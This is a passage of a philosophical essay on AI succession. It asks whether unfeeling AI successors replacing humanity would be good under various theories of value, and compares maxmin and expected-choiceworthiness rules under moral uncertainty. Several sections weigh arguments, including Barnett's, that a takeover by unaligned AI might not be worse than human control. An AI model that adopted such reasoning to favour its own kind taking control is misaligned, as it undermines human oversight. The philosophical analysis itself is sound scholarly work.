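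On the simple preference view, a future of unfeeling successors is excellent because they get what they want. On Mogensen's version, the value of that future depends on whether the successors have emotions. According to many theories of emotion, a being must monitor its own body to have emotions, and chatbots have no bodies, although Mogensen worries that these theories may be too focused on animals.

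Mogensen also discusses autonomy as a basis for moral importance that doesn't depend on welfare. A being that can reflect on its desires and direct its own life might be entitled to have others leave it alone, even if nothing could benefit or harm it. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans" who are conscious and have serious intellectual and moral goals, but never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. Mogensen shares Chalmers's intuition that it would be monstrous to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. However, he suspects that autonomy might require consciousness, because experience may be what justifies a being's beliefs.

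Even if the unfeeling successors were autonomous, their autonomy would mostly affect how they should be treated once they existed. A duty not to interfere with them would not give us a reason to create them, and a theory of value needs such a reason to rank a world full of autonomous successors above an empty one.

### Complexity, intelligence and the spread of life

Some of the most enthusiastic supporters of succession talk about intelligence or life itself. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the "Worthy Successor" symposium, which, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, took place at the New York Academy of Sciences.

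According to the same article, he told Brad Carson that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, describes advanced AI as a way to "radically expand the process of life beyond humanity" and covers the question of which intelligences would deserve to steer the future.

The phrase "worthy successor" leaves open what makes a successor worthy, so it is not a theory of value by itself. Faggella's guests give different answers. Martin Rees's condition is consciousness, while The Trajectory's Kristian Rönn episode is titled "A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian Life". Both sound like consciousness-based views, and both suggest that a civilisation without feelings would not be worthy. Expanding the process of life is closer to a theory, because it identifies something a future could contain more or less of. A complete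 theory would also need a way to compare two futures that both expand life, such as a huge uniform one and a smaller but more varied one.

Other supporters mainly reject the idea that humans are special. Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that opposable thumbs won't be the permanent centre of all moral value, as reported in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The AI researcher Richard Sutton compares AI systems to children and denies that human DNA is sacred, according to the Journal's account, reposted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. They are probably right about thumbs and DNA, but few defenders of humanity think its value depends on either. You could accept both remarks and still think that only happiness matters.

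According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Desirable" is a claim about value, but "natural" doesn't support it, since extinction by asteroid would also be natural.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology and especially AI to advance as fast as possible, often comes up in discussions of AI succession. Its best-known ally is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he believes AI will bring a golden age of radical abundance instead of killing us all. Somebody who cares only about humans could accept this prediction about human welfare, so supporting acceleration in this sense doesn't commit anyone to succession.

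A commenter on an essay by Matthew Barnett about unaligned AI comes closer to a real theory. The commenter, who was researching the subject for a PhD, suggests that the basic cosmic value might be "created complexity", which would include art and other things with no obvious economic use, as well as trillions of diverse thinking machines. The commenter admits that the idea is vague.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, reasoning and achievement, are good for you whether or not you enjoy or want them. Perfectionism, one version of this view, holds that a good life for any being consists in developing the capacities that make it what it is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply perfectionism to Voyager, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Each time Voyager works out how to make a new item, it adds the instructions to a library of skills and uses them to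 make harder items. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if perfecting your capacities is good for you, systems like Voyager could come to have significant wellbeing.

The best argument for such theories is that pleasant experience doesn't seem to be enough for a good life. A person who spent her life in a machine that gave her delightful illusions would feel wonderful, but many people think she would be missing something important, like real achievements. If achievement matters beyond how it feels, perhaps it also matters when no one feels anything. That last step is weak, because the example shows at most that experience isn't sufficient for a good life, and Erler's AlphaZero world suggests it may still be necessary.

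Perfectionism also differs from a pure complexity view because it concerns what is good for an individual. If complexity is valuable in itself, it could be valuable without being good for anybody, so even a vast machine with no goals might have value.

Anyone who values complexity in itself also has to choose a measure. One standard mathematical measure of a text's complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A page of random letters then scores higher than a page of Shakespeare, because nothing shorter than the page will reproduce it. A supporter could sensibly reply that only organised complexity counts, but she then has to explain which kinds of organisation are valuable, and she may end up choosing those that conscious beings enjoy or care about.

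Intelligence has a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten points out that even an AI devoted to making paperclips would want to study physics, because physics would help it make them. If scientific knowledge is valuable wherever it occurs, a galaxy of paperclips would contain a good deal of value. Some people will accept this, but it makes the theory much less attractive.

Critics have also attacked the motives and consistency of successionists. The website Futurism criticizes them for treating humanity as an expendable stepping stone while presupposing that intelligent, conscious beings have an important role in the universe. These views are consistent if what makes humans important is something their successors would have more of. The Vox writer Sigal Samuel discusses on the podcast The Gray Area how the movement borrows religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. This borrowing might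 explain why people find succession appealing, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

On complexity and perfectionist views, the unfeeling successors would have great value, perhaps more than humans. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether beings with greater capacities could deserve priority over us, just as a human life deserves priority over a frog's. If intelligence or achievement gives a life its value, it is hard to see why that value should stop increasing at the human level.

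### Human-centred views

Many people would reject all this and prefer a human future. Some have impartial reasons. They think humans are more likely to produce happiness or some other good, and they would change their minds if the successors would produce more of it. Others favour humans as such. You can find out which group you belong to by imagining successors who have more of everything you admire in people, including rich feelings, kindness and art. If you would accept them, your view is impartial.

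By this test, Lavazza and Vilaça are impartial, despite writing that humans have "absolute intrinsic value". They base that value on sentience, consciousness and rationality, which other beings could have. They also rely on Guy Kahane's argument that if there is no valuable life elsewhere, life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe. This makes humans extremely important while they are alone, but not irreplaceable.

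Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* tests how far impartial reasons favour humans over unaligned AIs, by which he means AI systems that don't share human preferences. He starts from total utilitarianism, on which the best future contains as much wellbeing as possible, and finds no clear answer to whether a takeover by such systems would be worse than humans staying in control with the help of aligned ones.

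Barnett thinks a person's desire for a luxury watch is no more worthy in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, since fulfilling either could satisfy someone who matters morally. He also sees no reason why unaligned systems would be less likely than aligned ones to be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and aligned and unaligned systems will probably learn from similar data.

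A stronger argument for alignment is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and aligned AI systems would inherit this goal. Barnett replies that few people are utilitarians. Humans mostly create other conscious beings to use them, as they do with farm animals, and most would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. Unaligned AI systems might lack these inhibitions.

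The comments on Barnett's essay include two good replies. One commenter argues that most of the future's value will come from beings deliberately created to have wonderful lives, because such lives could contain far more value per unit of computing power than those of ordinary workers or consumers. The future's value would then depend mostly on who tries to create them, and the commenter expects thoughtful humans to reach roughly utilitarian conclusions more often than AI systems would.

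In another commenter's simple model, there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans keep control and each of their sets has equal influence, yours gets a weight of one in a thousand. If unaligned AI systems draw their values at random from the million, yours gets an average weight of one in a million, which makes human control a thousand times better by your standards.

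Barnett answers that human generations also replace one another, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. He asks why we should fear AI so much more if we tolerate that sort of change. The commenter replies that future humans will share much more of our background, including pleasure, pain and empathy. The factor of a thousand is certainly too precise, because AI systems trained on human writing wouldn't have random values. But if their values are even somewhat less like ours than our grandchildren's will be, human control is still the better choice under the model.

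Barnett and these commenters disagree mainly about facts. If the unfeeling successors satisfied more preferences than humans would, a preference utilitarian should choose them, but a hedonistic utilitarian should reject them.

Barnett considers two other outlooks. The first gives the most weight to the lives of people who exist now or will soon. It favours human survival without assuming that the species is special. It also gives a reason against delaying AI, because advanced AI might greatly extend these people's lives. Barnett suspects that slowing AI down would be bad for people alive today unless the chance of extinction or something similar is at least one in three.

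Barnett calls the other outlook human species preservationism. It holds that the continued existence of the human species matters most, regardless of total wellbeing. Someone who held it might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions of people die, to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects the view partly because it discriminates by species.

However, you can favour humans without claiming that they are worth more. Parents don't usually think their own children are objectively more valuable than other people's, but they still put them first. *Why I am not a successionist* defends a similar partiality towards our descendants, even if they spread more slowly than AI would and produce less total value. It contrasts two ways chimpanzees might have been succeeded. In one, they evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and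 the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. A chimpanzee would have reason to object to the second outcome, even though the llamas might be admirable.

This reply avoids the charge that human-centred views rest on a mistake about which beings matter, but it makes those views partial. A partial view ranks futures from our position, so the llamas could rank them differently without anyone being wrong. It gives humans a reason to favour a human future, but doesn't show that such a future is better from everyone's point of view.

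A successionist can also try to use partiality to argue for AI successors. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* argues that people have always identified with the next generation, however strange the future looked, and that the next generation might be made of silicon. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks people picture AI systems as children too readily. He argues that it would be just as accurate to compare them to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe. Training on human writing gives AI systems some connection to us, but it isn't obvious that this is enough to make them family.

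Other people care about continuity more than descent. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare test", which asks whether a future civilisation could still appreciate his plays. The worry is that families, lovers and enemies might change so much that Shakespeare would have nothing left to tell anyone. Unfeeling successors could analyse the plays brilliantly, but they would presumably fail the test if they had no such relationships.

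There is also a case for preserving humanity simply because it already exists. *Alignment and succession* describes an engineered forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, no ticks and wolves that never attack people. The author would love such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace all the others. Someone can think a new thing is better and still want to keep the old one. This argument supports adding AI successors to the world more than forbidding them, so it fits well with dividing the future.

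For someone strongly partial to humans, replacement by AI would be a disaster whether or not the successors were conscious. *Why I am not a successionist* makes one exception, saying it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. Partiality comes in degrees. A comment on *There are two moral worldviews* suggests that people differ in their "comfortable speed", which includes how much risk they would take to push the frontier and how much control they want over future generations. Someone mildly partial to humans might hand over part of the future if the successors' lives would be good enough.

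## How does maxmin over moral theories differ from maxmin over facts?

The unfeeling successors from the last section get most of what they want and run a complex civilisation. In this example, you know all the facts about them but not which axiology is right. For simplicity, the example covers only the consciousness, preference and complexity views and leaves out partiality towards humans.

| Option | Consciousness view | Preference view | Complexity view | Lowest value | Average (MEC with equal credences) |
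|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand over | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The numbers are invented, and for now we assume that all three views measure value on one scale. If you judge each option by its worst theory, you keep human control, because its lowest score is 10 and the lowest score for handing over is 0. If you instead have equal credence in the three views and maximise expected choiceworthiness, you hand over, because the expected score is 50, compared with 10 for keeping control.

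An equal split between humans and successors would be worth 5, 55 and 30 on the three views, if the values of the two halves are added together. The split is not the best option under either rule, because its lowest value is below that of human control and its average of 30 is below that of a full handover.

### Two rules that are easy to confuse

"Maxmin over moral theories" could mean two things. The simpler rule looks only at the worst theory:

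**W(A) = the minimum, over all admitted theories T, of CW(A, T)**

As before, CW(A, T) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to theory T. The formula doesn't include your credences, so once you include the consciousness view among the theories, handing over scores 0 however likely you think that view is to be right.

The other rule is closer to the one Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed for facts. You keep the weighted average from MEC, but you admit a whole set K of ways to divide your credence among the theories, and you judge each option by its lowest average:

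**M(A) = the minimum, over all c in K, of Σ c(T) × CW(A, T)**

Let c be your credence in the consciousness view, and suppose you split the rest equally between the other two views. Handing over has an average value of 75 on those two views, so its overall value is 75(1 − c). This falls below 10 only when c is above 13/15, or about 0.87. If your set of credences in the consciousness view runs from 0.2 to 0.6, the lowest value of handing over is 30, so you hand over. You keep human control only if the set reaches that threshold.

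The threshold depends a little on the equal split of the remaining credence. It would be 0.8 if all of that credence went to the complexity view and 0.9 if all of it went to the preference view. These are high credences, but some people who find the consciousness view obvious would include them.

The two rules agree if K contains every possible division of credence, because one of those divisions puts all credence on the worst theory. With any narrower set they can disagree, as they do here. So if someone says she is "ambiguity averse about morality", you still don't know much about what she would do.

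The factual counterpart of the worst-theory rule judges each option by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Hardly anyone lives that way, since you would never cross a road if any alternative had a slightly better worst outcome. Maxmin over facts is milder because it calculates expected values first and then takes the minimum. The credal version of maxmin over theories is milder for the same reason, so it seems to me the fairer comparison with the factual rule.

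The worst-theory rule has one practical advantage, which is that you don't need to decide how many theories there are. If someone divides the consciousness view into 14 slightly different versions and gives every theory on the new list equal credence, the average value of handing over drops to 150/16, or about 9.4. MEC then favours human control, even though only the way the theories are divided has changed. A careful user of MEC would avoid this by dividing the original credence of 1/3 among the versions, a step the worst-theory rule doesn't need.

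### Being unsure about both at once

In practice you would also be unsure whether the successors were conscious. Kernohan (2021), in *Descriptive Uncertainty and Maximizing Expected Choice-Worthiness*, adds uncertainty about facts to MEC. A cautious version needs a minimum as well, and you can build one by extending Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula to cover theories along with states of the world:

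**J(A) = the minimum, over all q in Q, of Σ q(T) × q(s | T) × v(A, s, T)**

The sum runs over every pair of a theory T and a state of the world s, and each q in the set Q assigns probabilities to these pairs. Here q(T) is the credence in T, q(s | T) is the credence in s given that T is right, and v(A, s, T) is the value of option A in s according to T. If Q contains only one assignment, the formula becomes ordinary averaging over facts and theories. If Q places no limit on the credences in theories, the formula becomes the worst-theory rule, with a further minimum over the facts for each theory.

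We can separate the effects of the two kinds of caution by returning to the earlier assumption that, on the consciousness view, a successor civilisation is worth 100 if it is conscious and 0 if it isn't. On the other views it is worth 100 and 50 either way, and human control is still worth 10. The table gives the value of handing over.

| How you treat the theories | Credence of 0.3 that the successors are conscious | Any credence from 0.05 to 0.6 |
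|---|---|---|
| Equal credence in each | 60 | 51.7 |
| Worst theory only | 30 | 5 |

You keep control only in the bottom right cell, where you are cautious about both the facts and the moral theories. If you are cautious only about the facts, the preference and complexity views keep the average high enough to favour handing over. If you are cautious only about the theories, a 0.3 chance of consciousness makes handing over worth 30 even on the least favourable theory, which is enough to favour it. The case against handing over is even weaker under the credal rule. With the same range of 0.05 to 0.6 for the chance of consciousness, you would keep control only if your credence in the consciousness view exceeded about 0.93.

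The minimum has to be taken over facts and theories together. Suppose you are evenly split between the preference and complexity views, and don't know whether the successors will build one uniform civilisation or many varied ones. The uniform civilisation is worth 100 on the preference view and 10 on the complexity view. The varied ones are worth 60 and 50. The average is 55 either way, so not knowing which they will build doesn't lower it. But if you took the worst case for each theory first and then averaged, you would combine 60 from the varied civilisations with 10 from the uniform one and get 35, which is impossible because the successors' civilisation would have to be both varied and uniform.

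### When the facts depend on the theory

In the civilisation example, you could learn which axiology was right without learning anything about what the successors would build. Moral and factual questions are harder to separate for consciousness, because your view of what it is may affect both how likely you think AI systems are to have it and how much you think it matters.

Suppose you are evenly split between two accounts of consciousness. If consciousness is a kind of information processing, you would give the successors a 0.4 chance of being conscious, but consciousness would seem less special to you, so your credence in the consciousness view of value would be only 0.2. If consciousness requires living tissue, the successors would have no chance of being conscious, and your credence in the consciousness view of value would be 0.8.

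If the consciousness view of value is right, the living-tissue account is probably right too, so the successors are less likely to be conscious than your overall credence of 0.2 suggests. By Bayes' rule, the information-processing account then has a probability of 0.2, which gives the successors a 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 chance of being conscious. On the consciousness view, handing over is therefore worth 8, rather than the 20 you would get from your overall credence. Using 8 instead of 20 reverses the decision under the worst-theory rule, because human control is worth 10. Under MEC, it only lowers the value of handing over from 47.5 to 41.5.

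Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* illustrates the general problem with a thought experiment. An angel brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. The angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good. Heloise shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. She is evenly split between two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are reversed.

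Obviously, she should open the box. But she has a credence of 0.5 that it contains an azzip, so on each theory the expected value of opening seems to be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Leaving it shut is worth 0. If she uses these figures, MEC favours leaving it shut.

Podgorski points out that even a very modest dominance principle goes wrong here. According to this principle, if you ought to do something on every theory you find credible, given your beliefs about the facts, then you ought to do it. Given Heloise's credence of 0.5 in each creature, both of her theories favour leaving the box shut, yet she knows that opening it would be better whichever theory is right.

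He solves this by using credences about the facts conditional on each theory. If Theory A is right, the honest angel must have brought an azzip, so opening the box is worth +1. If Theory B is right, the box must contain a buzzip, and opening it is again worth +1. In a companion case, an equally honest devil brings a box that will do something very bad. Heloise's overall credences are the same as before, but the conditional ones give opening a value of −2. A rule that uses her credences about facts and theories separately can't distinguish the two cases.

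Maxmin needs the same repair, which is why the combined formula contains q(s | T). With this term, Heloise could have no idea how to divide her credence between the theories and still value opening the angel's box at +1 under every admissible assignment, so the option isn't ambiguous. If she instead let the theory and the creature vary separately, she would include the combination of Theory A and a buzzip, value opening the box at −2, and refuse a gift she knew to be good.

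Podgorski mainly argues against philosophers who think that uncertainty about moral theories has no bearing on what you should do. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, replies on their behalf that Heloise can ignore the creatures and the theories, because she can conclude that opening the box is good just from trusting the angel. Robinson compares this to a friend offering you a pie from a bakery that also sells prank pies full of exploding ink. You can't tell the pies apart by name, but your friend gives you good ones 90% of the time. If a good pie is worth +1 and a prank pie −2, eating it has an expected value of 0.7, and the bakery's naming system doesn't matter.

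That seems right about Heloise, but the shortcut requires someone you can trust to tell you how good the result will be, and nobody can do that for AI succession. Anyone who wants to consider several axiologies still needs to ask what the successors would probably be like if each one were right.

Successors who could work out the correct axiology and wanted to act on it would be the closest thing to the angel. Suppose you have a credence of only 0.05 in the consciousness view. If it is right, there is a 0.9 chance that the successors will discover this and fill the future with happy conscious beings. If it is wrong, the chance that they will create such a future is 0.01. Handing over then has a value of 90 on the consciousness view, because that value should be calculated on the assumption that the view is right. Using your overall credence in a conscious future, about 0.055, would wrongly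 give 5.5. The worst theory for handing over is now the complexity view, at 50, so even the worst-theory rule favours handing over.

This argument for succession is clever, but its premise is very optimistic. The successors would need to be good at ethics and also motivated by what they found, and a system could easily be good at ethics without being motivated by it. The argument also relies on your own estimate of 0.9, which may be as ambiguous as anything else in the example.

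Robinson also describes a case in which moral and factual uncertainty are almost indistinguishable. Tia must decide whether to let doctors inject her child with an intelligence serum, and she is torn between two moral theories. She believes that a new superintelligent AI knows everything and answers truthfully. Her uncertainty about which theory the AI would call true if she asked is therefore just her moral uncertainty in another form, although it looks like uncertainty about a machine.

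Someone who applied maxmin to facts and MEC to moral theories could therefore get two verdicts on Tia's choice, depending on how the choice is described. The same could happen with the question "Would a perfectly wise observer approve of AI succession?" Robinson presents Tia's case as a challenge to people who disregard moral uncertainty entirely. She thinks they can answer it by defining the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Someone who mixes decision rules would also need such a definition.

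### What evidence can do

Researchers can change the range of probabilities that the successors would be conscious by studying AI systems. It is less clear what would count as evidence about value. Podgorski thinks it is too neat to suppose, as is common, that people learn facts through observation and experiment but assess moral theories through pure insight or by adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together. Learning where human intuitions come from or what other people believe can affect how far we trust those intuitions. MacAskill and Ord give the example that if everyone in the world came to accept a moral theory after lengthy reflection, that would be a reason to take it more seriously.

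Such evidence can matter under the credal rule. Suppose your credence in the consciousness view could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. At 0.9, handing over is worth 7.5, so you keep control. You then learn something twice as likely if the consciousness view is wrong as if it is right. The top of your range falls to about 0.82, and the lowest value of handing over rises to 13.6, so you hand over. It is hard to agree on a likelihood ratio like this one. Consciousness researchers disagree about likelihood ratios too, but they can test some of their theories' predictions.

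Under the worst-theory rule, the same evidence doesn't change the decision. A theory counts fully until you remove it from the list, and evidence rarely justifies reducing a credence to zero. MacAskill and Ord argue against zero credence even in absolutist moral theories that they firmly reject. If you include every theory with a credence above zero, your list may grow as philosophers invent new theories, but it will almost never shrink. You could require a minimum credence, such as 0.05, but then you would have to defend that number, and a small change in credence could reverse the decision.

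### The missing common scale

Maxmin over facts compares numbers that all come from one axiology. On the consciousness view, for example, the 100 for conscious successors and the 0 for unconscious ones are both amounts of good experience. In the main table, which applies maxmin over moral theories, the 0 on the consciousness view is an amount of good experience, but the 100 on the preference view is an amount of preference satisfaction. Ranking that 0 below that 100 requires a comparison that neither theory provides.

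Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two difficulties in comparing moral theories. Theories can disagree about what makes an option worth choosing, which leaves no obvious way to convert one theory's units into another's. Even theories that agree on this can be written with different numbers, and nothing in the theories determines how to line those numbers up. Both difficulties affect MEC as well as maxmin, so both rules' results in the main table, and therefore the disagreement between them, depend on the assumed scale.

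### Who decides which theories count?

Somebody has to choose the admissible probabilities for facts as well. The Digital Consciousness Model, for instance, uses 13 stances on consciousness that somebody had to select. But that selection could draw on a scientific literature, and other specialists can criticise it. There are experts on moral theories too, but letting them settle which values a society takes into account is much more controversial.

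*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a government considering a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The decision-maker supplies the credences in three moral theories and the scores for each option. The table below adds a last column with each option's lowest score.

| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | MEC | Worst theory |
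|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | 10 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

MEC favours a full lockdown, and the worst-theory rule favours no lockdown. If an official removes the libertarian theory, which has the least credence, and scales up the other two credences in proportion, MEC still favours a full lockdown. But under the worst-theory rule, no lockdown goes from the best option to the worst, and the other two options tie at 20.

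Van de Poel rejects MEC for decisions like this, partly because a government owes people a justification in terms of moral reasons, and a weighted total doesn't provide one. Under the worst-theory rule, an official can at least name the theory that an option does badly on, but a citizen who doesn't accept that theory could reasonably ask why it was on the list. "We couldn't rule it out" is a weak answer when the same is true of so many other theories.

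Including every theory wouldn't solve the problem either. *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté, 2023) argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined if you define a moral theory in a reasonable and very minimal way. Côté extends this objection to every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty, which would include both versions of maxmin.

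## Should ambiguity aversion apply to moral uncertainty at all?

You could be cautious about whether the successors are conscious and still average across axiologies in the ordinary way. Anyone who wants to use maxmin over moral theories too needs an argument for extending the rule from facts to values.

### The argument from symmetry

MacAskill and Ord provide most of that argument. We are uncertain about many kinds of claim, whether biological or not, and whether necessary or contingent. We don't switch decision rules between these kinds, so it would be arbitrary to switch only for moral claims. Makins calls this the "Analogical View" and points out that nobody has one decision theory for the weather and another for elections.

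MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to talk about the chance that a moral claim is true, even if moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. The digit couldn't have been otherwise, but if you haven't calculated it, you should have a credence of 0.1 in a 7 and pay up to $1 for the bet.

They use the argument to defend MEC, but only on the assumption that expected utility theory is right for empirical uncertainty. They are open to replacing expected utility theory with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets a person give extra weight to bad outcomes. Their main claim is that we should use her theory for moral uncertainty if and only if it is correct for empirical uncertainty.

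They don't make the same claim about ambiguity aversion. Their remark that a modified view could accommodate imprecise credences doesn't include a rule for acting on those credences. But if maxmin is the right response to unknown probabilities about facts, and the subject matter makes no difference, then by the same reasoning it seems to be the right response to unknown credences in moral theories.

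Credences in moral theories are also at least as hard to specify as the probability that AI successors would be conscious. You can settle on 0.1 for the digit of π because there are ten digits and each turns up equally often in the long run. Nothing similar tells you how to divide your credence between the consciousness, preference and complexity views. Giving each view a third would be arbitrary, because splitting one of them into several versions would change the equal shares. Nobody could ever settle a bet on which view is right. If you refuse to name a single probability that AI successors would be conscious, you have at least as much reason to refuse to name one for an axiology.

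Maxmin can lead people to abandon their own plans and to pay to avoid free information. If those problems make the rule irrational under uncertainty about facts, they also make it irrational under uncertainty about moral theories.

### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that moral uncertainty bears on what you ought to do. Makins attributes to Harman and Weatherson the view that you ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires. This position, often called externalism, has some appeal. A slaveholder in 1800 who sincerely doubted that the welfare of enslaved people mattered still ought to have freed them, and his doubts don't seem to weaken that obligation.

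Weatherson's example is Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful but won't move him. He thinks appreciating beauty probably wouldn't make his life better, but he isn't certain. He would give up nothing by visiting, so the visit might be better for him and can't be worse. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he goes home.

MacAskill and Ord reply that we find it hard to imagine a visit that requires no sacrifice, because Bob could spend the time on something he enjoys. They suggest imagining instead that he has two equally long routes home, one of which passes great architecture. It then seems sensible for him to take that route, just in case.

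They also think Weatherson and Harman may be attacking a straw man. Most people who write about moral uncertainty ask what it is rational to do given your moral beliefs, which could differ from what morality requires. The slaveholder could act rationally, given his beliefs, and still do something terrible.

If the externalists are right, both MEC and maxmin over theories address a question that doesn't matter. Caution about factual uncertainty would still be appropriate, but you would evaluate outcomes using the true axiology. With the invented numbers for the unfeeling successors, you ought to keep control if the consciousness view is true and hand it over if either of the others is, which is little help if you don't know which view is true.

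A more useful test is which decisions look reasonable when someone is morally uncertain. MacAskill and Ord describe Rebecca, who is evenly split between two theories of what makes her life go well, one that values pleasure and one that values self-realisation. She can have a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure self-realisation, or a life with almost as much of each as the pure lives offer. The mixed life is clearly the best choice. MEC and the worst-theory rule both select it, so her case supports hedging but gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

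MacAskill and Ord's case of Susan distinguishes MEC from the worst-theory rule. Under MEC, Susan splits her vial of medicine between Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte. Under the worst-theory rule, she gives it all to Anne, because that guarantees 50 points while splitting it could be worth only 49. This looks like a serious mistake, because she lets Charlotte die to avoid losing one point on one theory when splitting the vial would gain 48 on the other.

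The credal version of maxmin does much better. Splitting the vial beats giving it all to Anne if the credence that chimpanzees have full value is above about 2%, so Susan splits it unless her credal set includes credences below that.

Some philosophers reject hedging because they think it relies on comparing values across moral theories, which they consider impossible. Van de Poel lists Hedden and Ittay Nissan-Rozen among the critics of such comparisons. If the comparisons are meaningless, the objection applies to MEC and both versions of maxmin, but not to a rule like acting on the theory you find most likely, which doesn't require them.

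### Rowe and Voorhoeve on the burden of uncertainty

Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve defend ambiguity aversion in decisions that affect other people. As Jabarian explains their theory, facing unknown odds is a burden that makes a person's prospects worse. Suppose Ann will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a 50% chance of curing her. Another will either cure her or do nothing, and nobody knows the odds. Rowe and Voorhoeve think her doctor should prefer the treatment with known odds.

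Rowe and Voorhoeve extend ambiguity aversion to groups. Suppose Ann and Bea are both going blind and a doctor can cure only one of them. They would rather give each woman a 50% chance than use a process with unknown odds. Exactly one woman gets her sight back either way, but the unknown odds make both women's prospects worse.

This argument is about a burden on people, so it doesn't transfer easily to moral theories. A moral theory isn't harmed when we are unsure whether it is true. If successors would suffer from our uncertainty about their value, we should include that suffering in the valuation, but it wouldn't be a reason to use maxmin across theories.

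### Bradley's argument for neutrality

Bradley (2022) shows in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* that three plausible assumptions rule out ambiguity aversion when you judge impartially how well things go for a group of people.

- Outcome Anonymity: it doesn't matter who gets which level of wellbeing. One point for Jocelyn and none for Kit is as good as the reverse.
- State Dominance: if one plan's outcome is at least as good as another's however the world turns out, the plan is at least as good overall.
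- Pareto for Equivalent Outcomes: if one plan is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Bradley applies this only when the plans don't differ in how equal their outcomes are. Either they produce the same levels of wellbeing for different people in every state, or everyone in each state is equally well off.

He uses two urns of ten balls, each ball black or white. The risky urn has five of each colour, and the ambiguous urn has an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball from each urn. Under plan I, the colour of the ball from the risky urn determines whether Jocelyn or Kit gets a point of wellbeing, and under plan II, the ball from the ambiguous urn does.

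| Ball from risky urn | Ball from ambiguous urn | Plan I | Plan II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Jocelyn | Jocelyn |
| Black | White | Jocelyn | Kit |
| White | Black | Kit | Jocelyn |
| White | White | Kit | Kit |

In every row, under both plans, one person gets a point and the other gets nothing. By Outcome Anonymity the two outcomes in each row are equally good, so by State Dominance the plans are equally good. But if unknown odds make a person's prospects worse, plan I is better for both Jocelyn and Kit, so by Pareto for Equivalent Outcomes it is better overall, which is a contradiction. Supposing that ambiguity is bad for Jocelyn but not for Kit doesn't avoid this, because Bradley also proves from the same assumptions that a given prospect must be equally good for everyone.

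So ambiguity can't make individual prospects worse. Bradley then shows that it can't make the group's prospects worse either. He replaces each outcome with an equally good one in which everybody has the same wellbeing. The plans are now equally good for each person, so they must be equally good overall.

Rowe and Voorhoeve's verdict on Ann and Bea conflicts with the first two assumptions, but they have an independent reason to reject State Dominance. They would rather choose between the women by a fair lottery than simply treat Ann, although exactly one is cured either way. They think fairness depends on people's chances as well as on outcomes.

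### Does Bradley's argument carry over from people to theories?

The most literal translation, which replaces Jocelyn and Kit with moral theories, doesn't work well. Outcome Anonymity would mean that an option worth 100 on the consciousness view and 0 on the complexity view is as good as one with those scores swapped. You have no reason to accept that if you are 90% confident in the consciousness view. Besides, Jocelyn and Kit both exist and matter, whereas at most one of two rival theories is right.

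Putting theories in the place of the balls works better. Bradley's states are combinations of whatever factors determine people's wellbeing, and the correct theory of wellbeing could be one of those factors. Suppose Jocelyn is a happy human who never gets what she wants, and Kit is an unfeeling AI system that always does. Jocelyn has a wellbeing of 1 if the consciousness view is right and 0 if the preference view is right. For Kit these numbers are reversed.

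We can compare this with a plan in which a fair coin decides which of them has a wellbeing of 1 on both views. One being has 1 and the other has 0 whatever happens. If being unable to settle on a credence in the consciousness view made both beings' prospects worse, Bradley's contradiction would follow again. Bradley doesn't make this extension himself, but it needs only his assumptions.

The argument applies less clearly to AI succession. Bradley compares plans for a fixed set of individuals, while keeping control and handing it over would bring different beings into existence. His evaluator also cares only about wellbeing, so the argument doesn't cover a complexity view on which a future can be valuable without being good for anyone. People who are partial to humans would reject Outcome Anonymity.

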